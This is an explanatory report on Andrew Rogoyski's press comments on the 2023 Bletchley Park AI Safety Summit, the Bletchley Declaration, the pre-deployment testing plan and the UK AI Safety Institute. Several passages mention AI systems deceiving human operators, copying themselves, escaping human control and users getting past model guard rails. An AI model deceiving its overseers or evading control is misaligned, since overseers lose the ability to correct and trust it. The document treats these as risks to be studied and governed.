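# Andrew Rogoyski on the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

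## The summit, its outcomes and the commentator

Andrew Rogoyski is Director of Innovation and Partnerships at the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, part of the University of Surrey in Guildford. He commented in the press on the first international AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. He trained as a physicist. In *Andrew Rogoyski* (2023), an interview by Archives of IT, a charity that records the history of British computing, he described a doctorate at King's College London on making soft X-rays with high-energy lasers. He then worked at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory and moved to the computing company Logica in 1990. There he worked on passive sonar (listening for submarines and ships at long range) and first encountered AI, as expert systems and very small neural networks. He later ran the space division of QinetiQ, a defence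 technology company, and was seconded for two years to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of British government, where he wrote the first UK strategy for cyber exports, according to the University of Surrey's *Andrew Rogoyski*. He came to Surrey in 2020 after a career of some 30 years, mostly in industry, and his job there is to build partnerships and help new businesses start. Most of the scientific papers in his university biography concern lasers, sonar and image recognition. He could offer journalists long experience of engineering and of Whitehall, which probably suited a story about AI policy better than a narrower research record would have done.

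In the same interview, recorded in March 2023, before the summit, Rogoyski told Archives of IT that he had tried to sign that week's open letter calling for a pause on the next generation of AI models, but that the servers had crashed under the demand. He also thought the government had misjudged its new White Paper on AI regulation. Ministers wanted to leave AI to the separate regulators of health, finance and other sectors, and he called it nonsense to have different regimes for one technology that works across all of them.

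Both of Rogoyski's full statements on the summit reached journalists through the Science Media Centre, a London charity that collects experts' comments on science news and sends them out. Its staff recruit scientists and engineers from respected institutions who publish in peer-reviewed journals and are willing to talk to the press. They do not choose people for their opinions, and they ask each expert to declare any interests, according to the charity's *FAQs from journalists* (2016). When a story breaks, they email comments to reporters as soon as they have them, sometimes in several batches over a day. They run a slower service for new research papers, which experts can read before publication, but the summit comments went through the fast one. His two statements are therefore a few hundred words each, with no references or replies to the other experts on the same page (21 in October and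 16 in November). Short remarks in them may summarise longer arguments that he had no room to make.

### Why Sunak called the summit, and why it was about frontier AI

In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He also ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, and warned that AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build (LBC, *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*, 2023). He argued that countries could enjoy AI's benefits only if they dealt with its risks, and that better chips and more computing power were advancing the technology at unprecedented speed. Officials restated this reasoning in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley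 Park* (2023). Developers expected to release considerably more powerful models in 2024, so those attending the summit saw a narrow window in which to act.

The UK government confined the summit to frontier AI. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. At the time, these were mainly large language models, such as those underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* explains that officials chose this focus because they believed a small set of serious harms was most likely to arise at the frontier or, in a few cases, from very specialised systems. The two risks they picked out were misuse, such as using a model's new abilities in a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced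 systems that people would want to be aligned with their intentions and values.

In July 2023 Andrew Strait, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models outside governance. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported a related suspicion that AI companies favoured the term because it would delay regulation and spare their current products. Strait had a point about the definition, since it changes whenever a company releases a better model. But that was hard to avoid for a meeting about models that did not yet exist, and a fixed definition would have gone out of date quickly.

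Participants did not keep strictly to the limit. On both days they discussed election interference, crime, bias and inequality, and many wanted governments to tackle these near-term harms as urgently as frontier risks. The UK government recorded the view that work on one set of risks did not exclude work on the other.

### The two days and the people in the room

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part. On 1 November the governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, and participants split into roundtables to discuss first the risks and then what each kind of organisation should do about them. On 2 November national leaders and their deputies met the heads of AI companies and some civil society representatives to discuss the testing of new models. Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, chaired a roundtable that day on international priorities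 up to 2028, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

The countries present also backed a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the writing, with an advisory panel drawn from the participating countries. His group was to summarise existing research without making policy recommendations. South Korea agreed to co-host a short virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next full summit a year later.

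Governments from every inhabited continent joined the Declaration, including the United States, the European Union, China, India, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China's presence mattered a good deal because a statement on the most advanced AI by the United States and its allies alone would have left out a country with major AI developers. According to the UK government, many participants agreed that the risks required them to look beyond "traditional groupings" and work with those who held different views and interests.

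Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists all 29 original signatories, but accounts of the number differ. Ministers spoke of "28 governments" in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Michael Huth of Imperial College London and Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath wrote of 29 nations or countries, while Jonathan Aitken of the University of Sheffield wrote of 28. The confusion probably comes from a closing note in the Declaration that lets the word "countries" include international organisations.

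The companies at the session on testing, most of them American, were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had published their safety policies on 27 October, after the government circulated an overview of good practice.

### What the Bletchley Declaration commits anyone to

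The Declaration is a little over a thousand words long. The signatories first discussed AI already in use in housing, employment, health, education and justice, and listed issues that needed attention there, including human rights, fairness, accountability, privacy, bias and the danger of manipulated or deceptive content. From frontier AI, they expected substantial risks, both from deliberate misuse and from unintended problems of control, where a model does not do what people intend. They attributed these risks partly to the fact that nobody fully understood the models' capabilities, which made the models hard to predict. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the use of frontier systems to amplify disinformation.

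The strongest passage of the Bletchley Declaration refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the declaration, although Sunak had spoken of extinction the week before. China and the United States thus acknowledged that a catastrophe was possible without specifying how severe it might be.

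The signatories affirmed that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through safety testing, evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) and other suitable measures. The next sentence is much softer, as the governments only "encourage" the relevant actors to provide transparency suited to the context about how they plan to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities.

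The governments set themselves a two-part agenda. They would identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, and each would develop domestic policies in proportion to the risks, including better testing tools and more public-sector expertise. They also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

Almost everything else in the Declaration is optional. The governments "resolve" and "affirm", they act "as appropriate", and they accept that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and law. They set no threshold above which a model would need approval, gave no one the power to inspect a developer, and did not promise to pass any laws. Rogoyski's complaint that the Declaration fell short of binding arrangements describes the text accurately, whether or not one shares his objection. It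 is hard to see how a document that had to suit the United States, China and the European Union could have been binding.

Participants also discussed stricter measures. According to the UK government, several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. One participant proposed that in certain circumstances governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, with "gates" to pass before release. Others wanted governments to start testing models early in training, or wanted an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at the later summits.

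### The understanding on testing

*Safety Testing* (2023), a separate UK government document from the second day, sets out the plan to test models before release. It had far fewer parties, namely the EU, the ten companies and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and the governments of Africa, Latin America and the Middle East did not join. No Chinese developers joined either, so the plan covered only American and European companies.

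The participants acknowledged the need to rigorously assess the risks of new frontier models before and after deployment, and to test for capabilities that could harm national security, public safety or society. Developers would remain responsible for devising and running safety tests. Governments recognised their growing role in ensuring outside evaluations of models developed in their countries. They planned to invest in the capacity to do this and, where safe, to share results with other countries where the models would be used. Shared standards were to follow "in due course".

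The government presented this as a change of principle. Sunak said that until then only the developers had tested their own models, and that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework", as quoted in Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). He overstated the first part. When he made the same claim in his October speech, Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* that AI companies already hired outside consultants to test their systems, and Mike Cook of King's College London noted there that public organisations and research laboratories tested them too. Both objections are sound, but a real gap remains because the developer still chooses what a hired consultant sees.

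The summit's documents differ on how far the plan closed that gap. In the chair's summary, the countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. In the session's statement, they "recognised the importance" of working together on testing, and governments "plan" to act "depending on their circumstances". Axios correctly called the agreement non-binding, since a company that released a model without outside testing would not have broken any rule.

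### The AI Safety Institute

The UK's own contribution to the testing plan was the AI Safety Institute. It grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Sunak and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had announced in April 2023 to build a team inside government that could evaluate the most advanced models. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June and that the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In his speech on 26 October, Sunak announced that the UK would set up a safety institute. Rogoyski welcomed the plan that week and set out how he would judge it.

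The launch came on 2 November. The Taskforce became the institute, its researchers formed the first staff and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Two other parts of its work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, stayed with the science and technology department, so the new body could concentrate on safety. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers also announced partnerships with Singapore and with a US AI Safety Institute, which Vice President Kamala Harris had announced the day before. (The British institute has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025.)

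Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The evaluations were to begin in four areas:

- abilities that could help an attacker, for instance in cybercrime or in biological and chemical science
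- effects on society, such as manipulation, bias and damage to democratic institutions
- the strength of a system's own safeguards against people who try to break them
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without help

The institute had fairly generous funding and computing power. The government had put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce, and it promised to maintain the 2024 to 2025 level of annual funding until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Its researchers would also get priority access to a new national network of supercomputers.

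According to its founding paper, the institute "is not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions about release. Officials also conceded that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a model can do or to show that its safeguards work, but they hoped the results would give early warning and help governments and companies make better decisions. Access to the models also depended on companies' goodwill. Leading companies had pledged earlier in 2023 to give the Taskforce priority access, and the UK government wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

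## Before the summit: his statement of 26 October 2023

Rogoyski responded to Sunak's speech the same day, in a statement in the Science Media Centre round-up. He was also responding to the discussion paper on frontier AI that the government had released alongside the speech, and he thought the paper summarised the state of the field well. He devoted four of his statement's ten short paragraphs to harms that people might cause with AI or suffer from it, such as fakes and lost jobs, and another to the worry that nobody yet knew how to make very powerful AI serve human interests.

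### Mixed messages and unsolved alignment

His first complaint was that messages about existential threat (the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control) should not be mixed with messages about economic opportunity, and he wanted clarity on both. He was probably reacting to Sunak's speech, which quoted a warning about extinction that hundreds of AI experts had signed in May 2023 and then told the audience not to lose sleep over it. A few minutes later, Sunak promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and predicted that a reputation for safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment. A listener could have thought Sunak was using the risk of extinction to promote Britain to investors.

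Sunak linked the two aims by arguing that the benefits depended on dealing with the dangers, but the aims can also conflict. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham pointed out in the same Science Media Centre round-up that the UK could not easily have the most industry-friendly rules in the world and also lead on safety. She added that a government hoping for AI jobs has a conflict of interest when it judges AI's risks. Rogoyski's criticism was milder, and he did not say which aim should take priority.

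Rogoyski wrote that AI had served people for years in search engines, drug discovery and work on climate change. He found the new language models very exciting but advised caution, because they had also brought the world a step closer to "truly intelligent machines". He wrote that powerful AI had to be aligned to human interests and that "nobody knows how to do that yet".

Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the company Aligned AI, was more confident in his contribution to the round-up. He wrote that his firm had made substantial progress in getting frontier AI to follow human intent, even in situations unlike its training data. He cited a result from CoinRun, a simple video game and a very different setting from that of a large language model. He also had a commercial interest in the claim. Even if his firm had made progress on part of the problem, Rogoyski could still be right that nobody had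 solved it.

Rogoyski had explained his caution more fully in March 2023, when he told Archives of IT about his failed attempt to sign the pause letter. He understood the letter as a call to hold back GPT-5, the next model in OpenAI's series, while people took a "cold hard look" at what they were about to do. He did not think it called for research to stop. Some people argued that the field was approaching artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) or an AI that its makers could not control. He acknowledged that others disputed this, but he wanted everyone to take the possibility very seriously.

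The interviewer asked whether a superintelligence might create itself. Rogoyski thought the most likely route was a series of AIs, each designing a more advanced successor, until the machines became too complex for people to understand. He was not sure people would recognise the result as intelligence, because it might think quite differently from them.

He was also troubled by the black box problem. A neural network stores what it has learned in billions of numerical weights, so its makers can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. At Logica he had worked on an expert system for sonar that displayed its reasoning in words, so the operators could follow each step. If a large neural network wrongly refuses someone a mortgage or makes a mistake while driving a car, often nobody can explain or correct the error. He did not connect this problem to alignment himself,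 but it probably helps to explain why he regarded alignment as unsolved, since it is hard to confirm that a machine's goals match human interests when nobody can read those goals.

### How he would judge the AI Safety Institute

Rogoyski welcomed the institute, especially because he expected it to publish its evaluations. He proposed to judge it by whether it could get access to AI under development in the United States, China and other countries, evaluate that AI quickly, and influence deployment around the world. Without access the institute would have nothing to evaluate, and a slow evaluation would come after the model had gone on sale. Even a prompt and accurate warning would achieve little if the developer ignored it.

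Sunak said that AI companies had already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models. This helped with American developers, but access to Chinese models was much harder to get. Open models partly solved this problem. In the August 2023 podcast *Democratizing AI for an Inclusive Society*, with Santos, Ruh and Milliken, Rogoyski noted that Meta had made its Llama models open source and that the Chinese company Alibaba had done the same with its own. The institute could download and test such models without anyone's permission, which makes Rogoyski's test of access easier to pass. His test of influence becomes much harder, because the institute would have little hope of influencing how the models are deployed. According to the UK government, participants in a summit roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI concluded that nobody can withdraw an open model once its developer has released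 it.

Speed depended partly on the state of the science. GO-Science, the UK government's science office, acknowledged in a paper on the future risks of frontier AI that there were no universally agreed metrics for particularly dangerous characteristics. The institute would have to work out what to measure as it went along.

Influence was always going to be the institute's hardest test, because it was not a regulator. In the Science Media Centre round-up, Wheeler suggested that every model should have to undergo an outside evaluation before approval for release, which would have supplied that influence. Rogoyski asked for influence but did not say where it would come from. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh expected less of the institute. He thought it would concentrate on specific national security threats, probably in close collaboration with the dominant companies, and would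 leave governments and citizens no better able to control them.

Rogoyski hoped the institute would take on something broader. Hundreds of organisations had published principles for AI, he wrote, but there had been very little progress in "making them stick", and he wanted the institute to look for practical ways to do it. Elena Simperl of King's College London described the same gap in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*. Studies of engineers and compliance teams had found that it was often unclear to them how to apply such frameworks, and that their tools and processes gave little support for doing so. Rogoyski's hope was reasonable, but an institute that mainly tested the most advanced models for dangerous abilities was perhaps not the obvious body to do this work.

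Rogoyski considered international collaboration paramount because, in his view, the UK had "very limited sovereign control" over frontier AI. He said companies, mainly in the United States and China, were investing billions and outpacing anything a single government could do. He had been blunter in August, when he told Santos and colleagues that the UK would not get much of a say in what happened in those two countries, which he compared to steamrollers. He also cited a paper that put universities' share of major AI systems at 4%, down from about 75% ten years earlier.

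He made the argument again after the summit, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK government response to AI regulation white paper consultation*. He said British businesses, public bodies and even schools were using generative AI without any UK controls. Ministers were proud of a £100 million investment, but the French company Mistral had raised about as much within four weeks of its formation. Kieran Zucker of the University of Leeds had disputed part of this argument in October, writing that open-source tools already let people build language models fairly cheaply, so most people could afford to do it. If he was right, it would be easier for Britain to build its own models but even harder to control everyone else's.

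Rogoyski did not comment in October on Sunak's refusal to "rush to regulate". Sunak had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied in the Science Media Centre round-up that lawmakers had often done so, for instance in the 1995 Data Protection Directive, by stating the values any technology must respect. Rogoyski's silence probably did not mean he agreed with Sunak. He had criticised the White Paper in March, and in May, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, he expressed relief that the government had noticed how far out of step it was with Europe, the United States and China. After the summit, when ministers said they would legislate once understanding of the risks had matured, he doubted that the country should wait.

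### Misuse, fakes and lost jobs

Rogoyski took it for granted that criminals, terrorists and hostile states would misuse AI. He called it a legitimate concern that a model might give them enough information to create new weapons. He thought it would be technically difficult to build AI that filters out sensitive information to prevent this, and ethically difficult to decide who chooses what to withhold.

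In the Science Media Centre round-up on the summit, Wheeler gave an example from biology that shows how closely the two difficulties are connected. Some specialised AI tools design proteins or DNA. She explained that even an expert may be unable to tell from the output whether a design could do harm, and that a list of designs these tools should never produce might itself be dangerous. Whoever drew up the list would have to keep it secret, so the public could not easily check their choices. Rogoyski did not suggest who should have that power.

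He feared what fakes could do to social norms and democracy, but he saw AI as an escalation of what social media had been doing for years. He advised people to rely on reputable sources and to make a habit of checking and challenging all of them. This is sensible, but it would be little defence against the threat he had described in May, when he asked readers to imagine a malicious AI that could manipulate what they perceived to be true. He was more urgent in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to survey of tech experts on concerns of AI deepfakes*, where he called it almost inevitable that people would use deepfakes in many of the elections of 2024.

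Rogoyski's views on AI and jobs changed a good deal during 2023. In early March, he wrote in *Why we shouldn’t worry about AI taking our jobs (yet)* (2023) that AI would probably not displace human work in the short term, because it produced too much plausible nonsense and media companies would still need human editors. He worried more about scammers cloning voices. He considered "all bets off" only with true artificial general intelligence. By the end of May, according to the Science Media Centre, he feared that companies would adopt AI so fast that the economy would suffer a shock like those from Covid and the war in Ukraine.

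In August he went further and told Santos and colleagues that some business sectors would probably not exist in 12 months. That week he had spoken to a young video production company that used to take two weeks to mock up a pitch for a client. Competitors using generative AI now did it in a day, and the company did not know whether it could adapt. A photography student had asked him whether there was any point in finishing a degree. Rogoyski said there was, because creative people would learn to use the new tools and their work would still be in demand.

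The October statement is calmer. Rogoyski accepted that AI would disrupt jobs, careers and whole industries, and wanted the companies that displaced workers to take some responsibility by supporting retraining. He did not say whether the law should require this, and a company cutting staff to save money has little reason to do it voluntarily.

He connected all this with education, writing that understanding AI was becoming a life skill now that careers might last years instead of decades. He credited Sunak with stressing education, but Jonathan Aitken of the University of Sheffield complained in the same round-up that the speech and the report lacked any focus on it. They may have been reacting to different remarks. Sunak's prepared text mentions education reforms only in passing, but when asked about jobs he called a "world-class education system" the best protection for the next generation,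 as LBC's *Sunak* (2023) reports.

### "Bad people" and the alignment problem

Rogoyski ended his paragraph on misuse with the line "The problem isn't AI, it's bad people." Three paragraphs earlier he had written that nobody knew how to align powerful AI to human interests. A misaligned system could do serious damage even if everyone who built and used it meant well. If he meant the remark about bad people to apply to AI in general, it contradicts what he wrote about alignment.

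He probably meant "the problem" more narrowly, as the problem of misuse, because the rest of that paragraph is about criminals, terrorists and hostile states. On this reading, his belief that bad people cause misuse is consistent with his belief that very advanced AI might escape human control without their help. His March interview supports this reading, since he spoke there of losing control of an AI without mentioning any wrongdoer.

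Even as a remark about misuse, it is too simple. The worry is that AI lets bad people do things they could not do before. According to the UK government, participants in the summit's roundtable on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and similar models already made it slightly easier for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. Rogoyski conceded much the same in his next paragraph, on weapons, where the remedy he considered was a filter, which would change the AI and not the people misusing it.

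Filtering also depends on alignment, because a filter works only if the model keeps behaving as its developers intended when a determined user tries to get around it. Tony Cohn of the University of Leeds had observed in the Science Media Centre round-up in May that users could often get past such "guard rails". Developers who cannot reliably make a model behave as intended cannot reliably stop criminals from using it, so the two problems overlap more than Rogoyski's wording suggests.

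Some of the harms on his list involve neither bad people nor misaligned AI. A company that replaces its video editors with software may be acting lawfully, and the software may work as its makers intended. Carelessness can also cause harm without either. In the May round-up, Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford said the real threat was "incompetent or malicious users", a wider group than bad people. Rogoyski had raised carelessness himself in March, when he told Archives of IT that somebody must be accountable for mistakes in the development of AI, including shortcuts and negligence.

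### Existential risk and near-term harms

Much of the criticism of Sunak's speech was that he had chosen the wrong risks. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaint that he was still too concerned with speculative catastrophes and not enough with the harm AI was already causing. In the Science Media Centre round-up, Mike Cook of King's College London called the talk of terrorism, chemical weapons and extinction emotive and a distraction from present risks. Rovatsos agreed with Sunak about bad actors but complained that he had ignored the enormous effects of AI systems already in use.

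Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath denied that there was an existential threat. He argued that part of the fear came from "emergent abilities", skills that language models seem to acquire without anyone programming them. His group attributed these to the models' command of language, their memory and their ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. He concluded that the models had no hidden capacity for reasoning, that users could control them, and that making them larger would probably not change this. But his argument covers only the effect of greater size. Developers have since improved their models' reasoning by other methods as well, so even if he was right about the models of 2023, his argument could not rule out danger from later ones.

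Rogoyski took the opposite view of emergent abilities. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at GPT-3 large language model*, he welcomed a paper on reasoning by analogy as a further hint that something unexpected might be happening inside these models. The disagreement matters because developers who cannot predict what their next model will be able to do cannot be sure in advance that it will be safe.

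Rogoyski's position was closest to Wheeler's. She wrote that the risks in the government's report were "not over-hyped". She thought that because society was behind in dealing with the concrete harms of AI, it should start early on existential risks to avoid repeating the mistake. Rogoyski did not set out the argument as she did, but he took both kinds of risk seriously. He gave far more space to fakes, jobs and misuse than to the loss of control, but he did not say that the summit had picked the wrong subject. He hoped education would get people beyond the old idea that AI is about "killer robots and job losses".

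He had not always separated the two kinds of risk. Asked in May about the warning of extinction, he told the Science Media Centre that the threat "could be real" but might not take the form people expected, and described an economic shock and a flood of false information. He added that people would adapt in the long term and find new jobs, so the shock he described would be severe but not existential. Others also stretched the term. According to the UK government, participants in the summit's roundtable on AI in society called the risks they discussed an "existential threat to democracy".

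The roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, reached conclusions that fit well with Rogoyski's caution. Participants judged that current models posed no existential risk and were fairly easy to control, because they needed prompting, usually failed at long-term plans and could do little in the physical world. They thought future models would probably improve in all these respects, and that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential risk from them. These views are compatible with Rogoyski's claim that nobody knew how to align powerful AI, since participants attributed the low risk from current models to the models' weakness, not to any success in giving them the right goals. They also thought that tighter restrictions, or even a pause in some aspects of frontier development, might be suitable in the near term. Rogoyski had tried to sign a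 letter asking for a pause seven months earlier, but he did not repeat the request in his October statement.

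## On the Bletchley Declaration: his statement of November 2023

Rogoyski called the Bletchley Declaration welcome but wrote that it "falls short of binding arrangements" to control and shape the AI that companies were developing so quickly. He thought the new British and American safety institutes were a sensible step, but he feared that AI would have moved on before the institutes were running and understood how to operate.

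He gave this verdict in the Science Media Centre round-up on the Declaration. Most of his statement responds to speeches from the first day of the summit. This time he wrote nothing about extinction, lost jobs or criminals. He did not say whether he attended, and he could have followed the main speeches from elsewhere, since journalists quoted them the same day.

### Fast models and slow institutions

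Rogoyski argued that governments quickly needed controls with legal force, because AI would soon become much more powerful, public institutions learn slowly, and the governments at Bletchley had agreed only on principles.

Rogoyski cited Ian Hogarth, chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, who he said had "illustrated the anticipated growth of AI power in 2024". According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*, Hogarth told the audience that the computing power behind AI had grown by a factor of 10 million in ten years, or about fivefold a year if the rate was steady. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On the UK Summit* (2023) reproduced a progress report that Hogarth had published shortly before. In it, Hogarth expected a handful of companies to finish training models in the first half of 2024 that could bring another significant jump in capabilities.

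"AI power" can mean computing power or what a model is able to do, and more computing power does not guarantee a more able model. Hogarth admitted that nobody in the room knew how, or even whether, the next jumps in computing would lead to new abilities or harms. Rogoyski left out this caveat, but his argument still holds, because a government that waits to see whether they do will probably find out only once the models are on sale.

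He offered no evidence that the institutes would be slow, though he had spent two years in the Cabinet Office and may have been speaking from experience. The Taskforce's history partly supports him. Hogarth wrote that his hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join the government, which could not match what companies paid. When he arrived in June 2023, the department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. By February 2024 the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers, according to Hogarth's *third progress report* (2024), and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

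The institute ran the tests behind its first published technical results in April 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*. That was quick for a new public body, but it tested models that people could already use, and at Hogarth's rate of growth the computing power behind AI would have more than doubled since Bletchley. Just after the summit, Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, similarly noted that the computing power developers use in training would roughly double in the six months before the next meeting, in South Korea.

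The Declaration obliges nobody to do anything, which is the basis of Rogoyski's complaint about "good intentions and fine principles". After the closed roundtables, the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, made the same complaint about the companies. She told reporters that their safety policies sounded very nice but reminded her of schoolchildren marking their own homework, and that the companies admitted they did not know exactly what their products were doing. She wanted regulation as fast as possible and many more voluntary commitments in the meantime, but she did not want those commitments to be "the endgame".

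Van Huffelen's last point exposes a gap in Rogoyski's argument, because laws are usually slower than institutes. Data Center Dynamics reported from the summit that the EU had published its AI policy in 2020 and was still preparing a chapter on generative AI. If AI can develop too fast for a new institute to keep up in its first year, a law that takes three years to make will also fall behind. Rogoyski saw that control would have to come at a pace "unfamiliar to many policy makers", but he did not explain how legislators could reach it. They might pass a law that sets general duties and let a regulator update the technical details, which would be quicker than amending the law for each new generation of models.

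In the same round-up, Marc de Kamps of the University of Leeds thought a moratorium on risky AI would be impossible to enforce, since nobody could draw a technical boundary between useful and risky technology. This is a problem for anyone who, like Rogoyski, wants to shape "the type of AI" that companies develop. But rules can be binding without banning a technology. Shortly before the summit, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, had proposed compulsory registration of models above a certain level of capability, independent audits, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed defined red lines. Regulators would still have to decide where the lines lay, but they would not first have to sort all AI into useful and risky.

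### The speeches he drew on

Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, spoke in the opening session. Rogoyski credited her with saying that the debate should not set risk against benefit, because people have to deal with both at once. Data Center Dynamics reported a different remark, in which she called the choice between present and future risks "a false debate" and argued that rules made now would also help with more uncertain risks later. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduced, Kanjun Qiu, who runs an AI company and took part in the summit, also remembered an early keynote about a false debate between near-term and catastrophic risks. Jourová may have made both points, or Rogoyski may have misremembered.

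He concluded from her speech that people would enjoy the rewards of AI only if they created controls, "technically and legislatively", and ideally by international agreement. This was close to the view of Jourová, who asked for smart regulation combined with voluntary commitments. His agreement that risk and benefit belong together is harder to reconcile with his objection in October to mixing messages about existential threat and economic opportunity. That objection was probably about how politicians speak rather than how they make policy. The two views are then compatible, because a government can pursue both aims and should still explain each one clearly to the public.

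Rogoyski also reported that the United Arab Emirates had called for new forms of governance, unfamiliar to traditional government, that could keep pace with the technology. He did not name the speaker. A photograph in The National's *Bletchley Declaration targets 'harms' in a new age of AI* (2023) shows Omar Al Olama, the country's minister for AI, at Bletchley Park. The Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed heralds new era for humanity* describes a keynote in Dubai that October in which he had already called for a fresh approach to governing AI. "You cannot govern AI," he said, according to the Dubai Future Foundation's *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned to lead the development of AI applications*. He thought governments could govern only its use cases, the particular things people do with it.

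If Al Olama took the same view to Bletchley, Rogoyski adopted only half of it. A rule about use cases takes effect when somebody uses a model, whereas Rogoyski wanted to influence AI while companies were still building it. Al Olama seems to have moved closer to Rogoyski's position since then. The National (2026) reported that at a UN meeting in July 2026 Al Olama called for an independent judiciary so that institutions like the UN could shape the future of AI.

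Rogoyski found it interesting that China had stressed open source. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, did call for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology public "on open source terms", as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters, but "stress" may be a little strong. Wu also wanted developing countries to have more of a say, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, from the state news agency Xinhua, emphasized that point and did not mention open source.

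China had a practical interest in open models. NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023) reports that the United States had recently restricted sales of two more Nvidia chips that many Chinese developers relied on. A company short of chips gains a lot from models that others have already trained. Alongside China's remark, Rogoyski mentioned a loftier motive, an emerging consensus that AI must benefit everyone and not further concentrate power and wealth.

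Open models may well spread power more widely, but a Chinese scientist, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also warned at the summit that nobody can withdraw them, as McElroy recorded in *Five ideas to tackle AI frontier threats* (2023). Rogoyski did not say how he would weigh openness against control. The question has since become more pressing. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it described as the largest open-source model in the world, according to Fortune (2026).

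His last paragraph is an aside on the EU AI Act, which was then in the final stages of legislation. He noted that some people in Europe worried it would put European AI companies at a disadvantage, though not everyone agreed. He also mentioned what he called a "throwaway line" from Jourová, that the EU would let companies developing AI use some of its high-performance computers for free. He thought this could attract a lot of talent.

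Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had announced the offer in her State of the Union address in September, according to the Commission. At the summit, she said that start-ups already had access to the Lumi supercomputer in Finland and Leonardo in Italy (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). On 16 November the Commission announced plans to widen access, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC opens supercomputing resources to broader AI community* (2023). If Rogoyski was right about the offer's appeal, cheap computing could make up for some of the burden of strict rules, and a government could regulate AI companies and still attract them.

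### Other experts' verdicts

Robert Trager of the University of Oxford came closest to Rogoyski's view. He wrote in the Science Media Centre round-up that the summit seemed to have produced principles for cooperation without a roadmap, and that voluntary regulation was "very likely to be insufficient". He also compared the Declaration with President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that week, which imposed binding requirements under the Defense Production Act and other laws. The order strengthens Rogoyski's case because it shows that a government could act with legal force at fairly short notice, at least within its own borders.

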